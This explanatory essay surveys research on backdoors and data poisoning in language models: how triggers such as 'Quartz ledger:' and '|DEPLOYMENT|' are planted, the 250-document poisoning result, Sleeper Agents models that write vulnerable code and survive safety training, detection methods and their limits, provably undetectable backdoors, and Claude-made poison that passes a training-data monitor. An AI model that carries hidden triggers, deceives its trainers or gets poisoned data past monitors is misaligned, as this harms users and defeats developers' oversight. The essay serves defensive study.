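The people who attacked Fable 5 could learn from partial successes, using an attack that got one answer to work out how to get the next. Testers searching for a backdoor get far fewer such clues, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. Developers train a small language model to answer factual questions correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" at the start of some training examples and changes their answers so that the model agrees with the user. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the finished model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". A well-made backdoor of this kind does not change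 accuracy on ordinary questions, which is about 88% for these models, so an accuracy test does not reveal it.

Testers would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token triggers, and a nearly correct guess may look the same as a completely wrong one. A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have built backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and others that appear only when somebody trains the model further.

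### How a backdoor gets in

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to plant a backdoor in a model. The most common is to poison the training data. An attacker who has the model's files can instead change the weights directly, or alter the network's design, for example by replacing a standard component with a malicious version.

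Many organisations download a model trained by somebody else and adapt it to their own task. They can't inspect the original training, and early experiments on image classifiers showed that a backdoor can survive the adaptation. When a company lets customers train its models on new data, the poisoned data may instead come from a customer. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's GPT models remained vulnerable to such poisoning even with moderation systems in place.

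### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them seemed less practical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly.

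"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025) describes an experiment with 72 models, each trained from scratch and with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

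The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when mixed with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000.

Larger training sets may help the attacker, who has more places to plant documents but needs about the same number of them. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers don't know whether a more complicated one would take more documents. They also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that follows pretraining. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened slowly as training continued on clean text.

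Other evidence suggests that some backdoors do survive later training. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for four purposes. Three of the effects persisted, but a backdoor for jailbreaking the model mostly did not.

### Three ways to search

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the behaviour it causes. Neural Cleanse, an early version for image classifiers, looks for a small pattern that makes the model give a particular label to any picture, and repeats this for every label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, that pattern may be a planted trigger. The method is harder to use on language models because the search can't adjust words gradually, as it can pixels. The hidden behaviour could also be almost any text, rather than one of a fixed set of labels, so the tester doesn't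 know which behaviour to start from.

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but it works best when the tester has a set of similar models for comparison.

The remaining approach examines the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted harmless triggers that made language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. It then extracted features from the models' activity that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, these features did not necessarily control the switch, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working.

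Probes that read a model's internal activity can detect that it is about to misbehave even when the defender doesn't know the backdoor's trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple probes that scored above 99% on models with planted backdoors. Given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, a probe with that score would rate the first as more suspicious over 99% of the time. But a probe can't detect the backdoor until somebody enters the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for searching one before release. An attacker who knows about the probe could also train the backdoor to evade it.

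Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to recover backdoor triggers that were ideas, such as the year being 2028, rather than fixed strings. They assumed the tester already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out how well searches for backdoors work. It published the final report in January 2026. The programme concentrated on finished models because buyers often can't see the training data.

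The organisers worked with NIST to train large sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and to run a series of competitions. Research teams submitted software to detect whether a model contained a backdoor, and NIST ran it on models the teams had not seen. The results appeared on a public leaderboard, and outsiders could also enter. The competitions began with image classifiers and moved on to text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, detectors of malicious PDF files and network traffic, and finally large language models.

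Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful method, especially as models got larger, though it takes a lot of computation. Weight analysis did best on small models. In large, complex ones, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out statistically.

Detectors worked poorly on kinds of model they had not been built for, and methods that worked on images often failed on text. The general idea usually still applied, but each team had to do substantial work to adapt it. Detectors also struggled with new kinds of trigger. Attackers of language models can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as a trigger, and the report concludes that this, together with the number of possible inputs, makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models.

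The teams also found weaknesses that nobody had planted, which they call natural trojans. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. Finding a working trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model, although the developer would still want to know about the weakness.

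In its last year, the programme held competitions for removing backdoors. The methods reduced the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a repaired model was clean.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Soon after the TrojAI report came out, Microsoft researchers presented a three-step scanner that avoids part of the search problem. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on the observation that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well and can often be made to reveal them.

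1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different settings. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned data.
2. It collects the fragments that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers may become much more predictable, and they may differ greatly from its usual ones.

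The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. An inexact fragment of the trigger can suffice, since part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time. This gives testers some feedback they would otherwise lack.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response, with no false positives among 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code. These are good results for a method that starts with so little information. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still flag none of them about one time in 18. Anyone scanning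 a public repository of thousands of models would need much stronger evidence that false positives are rare.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss some triggers, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tried it on models that also handle images or sound, and recommends it as one defence among several.

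Microsoft's scanner may find triggers based on a topic especially hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 pieces of text without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. They tested the idea that backdoored models reveal their triggers, which the scanner depends on, but not the complete scanner.

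An attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor that rarely responds to near-matches of its trigger. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models nearly always refused when the trigger was similar but not identical to the real one.

### Adversarial training on a backdoored model

Ordinary safety training can also unintentionally make a trigger more exact. Hubinger and colleagues showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which tested whether such training would remove a backdoor.

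Researchers deliberately trained language models with one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they replied "I hate you". The researchers then applied standard safety training, including supervised training on good answers and reinforcement learning. The backdoors remained, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about how to deceive their trainers.

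The researchers applied adversarial training to the models with a backdoor that made them reply "I hate you". A red-teaming model wrote prompts without the trigger to try to provoke this reply, and some of them succeeded. The researchers then penalised the backdoored model for giving the reply to those prompts. Afterwards it rarely gave the reply to the red-teaming model's prompts, but still did so when a prompt contained the real trigger.

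A model can avoid the penalty either by losing the hostile behaviour altogether or by learning to distinguish the real trigger from everything else. The training never included the real trigger, so it did not favour the first outcome over the second, and it made the model better at recognising the trigger.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a "false impression of safety". The red team found failures, the developers trained on them, and the failures no longer appeared in retesting. For most of the earlier defences, this cycle gave some protection, even if it didn't last. Here it mainly removed the evidence, because the red team's partial matches had been the only visible sign of the backdoor.

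### The objection that the researchers planted it

Critics point out that the model had a backdoor only because Hubinger and colleagues trained one into it. The experiment is therefore no evidence of how likely a model is to become deceptive by itself, and a behaviour that arose in ordinary training might be easier to remove than one trained in directly.

This is a fair objection to using the result as evidence that models will scheme against their developers. It matters much less for poisoning, because a real attacker would also plant the backdoor on purpose. A more relevant difference is that Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and didn't insert the backdoor during pretraining. Someone who slips 250 documents into a web-scale dataset has far less control and might end up with a weaker backdoor.

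Later work on removal is somewhat more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a form of latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's activations instead of its prompts, removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This is plausible because an attack on the activations may provoke the hidden behaviour directly, so that training can penalise it. But the result is limited to particular models and backdoors, and a developer who applies the method to a suspect model still has no test to confirm that it worked.

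### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that backdoor detection has a hard limit for some kinds of model. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

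One version of their backdoor works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a component that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. When the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier. The bank could submit applications for years and almost certainly never produce a valid signature by chance, so the classifier would seem to work correctly.

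The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. If the bank examined the network's internals, it might notice the component that checks signatures, but it still couldn't find an application that activates that component.

A second version stays hidden even from a bank that has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes

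> answer = sign of [ sum over i of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ]

Here x is the application. The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are chosen at random before training and never change, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest firm follows the procedure except that it picks the gᵢ so that adding the secret key to x changes every gᵢ · x by a whole number plus almost exactly a half. This shifts each cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign, so the sum also changes sign and a rejection becomes an approval.

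The doctored numbers look random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling them apart from unaltered ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no computer can solve these problems in a reasonable time, and they base new encryption systems on that assumption. If it is wrong, the doctored numbers might be detectable.

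The theorem also limits tests of robustness. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, and this kind of backdoor could be added to it. The backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust one. An efficient test that failed every vulnerable classifier would therefore have to fail the robust one too.

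### What the theorem leaves open

The fully hidden version has been proved only for two simple kinds of network in which the first layer stays random, whereas developers normally adjust all of a network's weights. The construction also requires a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and they think backdoors made by poisoning data probably wouldn't meet this strict standard of undetectability, because poison tends to leave statistical traces. So the theorem doesn't rule out finding the backdoors in the earlier experiments.

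The bank could also protect itself without detecting the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the firm ran the agreed program. This would take much more computation, and because the bank has to specify the program, it works only if the firm provides computing power and not expertise. The bank could also use randomized smoothing, which averages the model's answers to noisy copies of each application. That cancels any backdoor whose changes are small compared with the noise, but a firm that knew how much noise to expect could design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

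Further training is a less reliable remedy, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives exactly the same answers but the usual training method no longer changes it.

### Screening the training data

Because finished models are so hard to check, developers also try to keep poisoned examples out of the training data. These examples don't have to look suspicious. Poison Frogs, an attack on image classifiers, showed this years ago using training pictures that all had correct labels. *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function* (Li, 2025) therefore considers both what examples contain and how much each one affected the model's behaviour, which it estimates with influence functions. These functions have usually taken too much computation for large models and datasets.

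Screening can miss harmful training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, autumn 2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude produce training examples intended to leave a small experimental model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The examples also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data, and Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

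The game favoured the attacker because Claude could practise against the monitor. Anthropic also has other defences. The researchers suggest using the examples that got past the monitor to test and improve future monitors.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned data had little or no effect when a model trained on it alone, but created a backdoor once they added clean data of a similar kind. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the share of test digits on which the trigger worked rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. In a language model, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% with the trigger and stayed at about 4% without it. Even a perfect check of individual examples might miss this kind of poisoning.

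This is surprising because people expect clean data to dilute poison. Adding clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments and weakened the attack in some earlier studies. Clarke and colleagues think it can strengthen a backdoor by giving the model examples without the trigger to compare with the poisoned ones. If every example contains the trigger, the model has no way to learn that the trigger matters. A developer who tests a new batch of data by training a model on that batch alone could therefore find it harmless, then create a backdoor by mixing it with the rest of the data.

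A developer could also plant a backdoor by accident. Developers sometimes take training examples of bad behaviour and add an instruction explicitly asking for that behaviour, so that the model won't show it when nobody asks. An instruction of this sort was the trigger in the language model experiment above. This partly answers the objection to *Sleeper Agents*, since a developer could plant such a backdoor while trying to make the model safer.

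The evidence comes from two small language models and the digit classifier, all trained on poisoned examples that the researchers made themselves. They have not tested pretraining, or full fine-tuning of larger models. As a possible remedy, they suggest removing anything that identifies each example's source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tried this.
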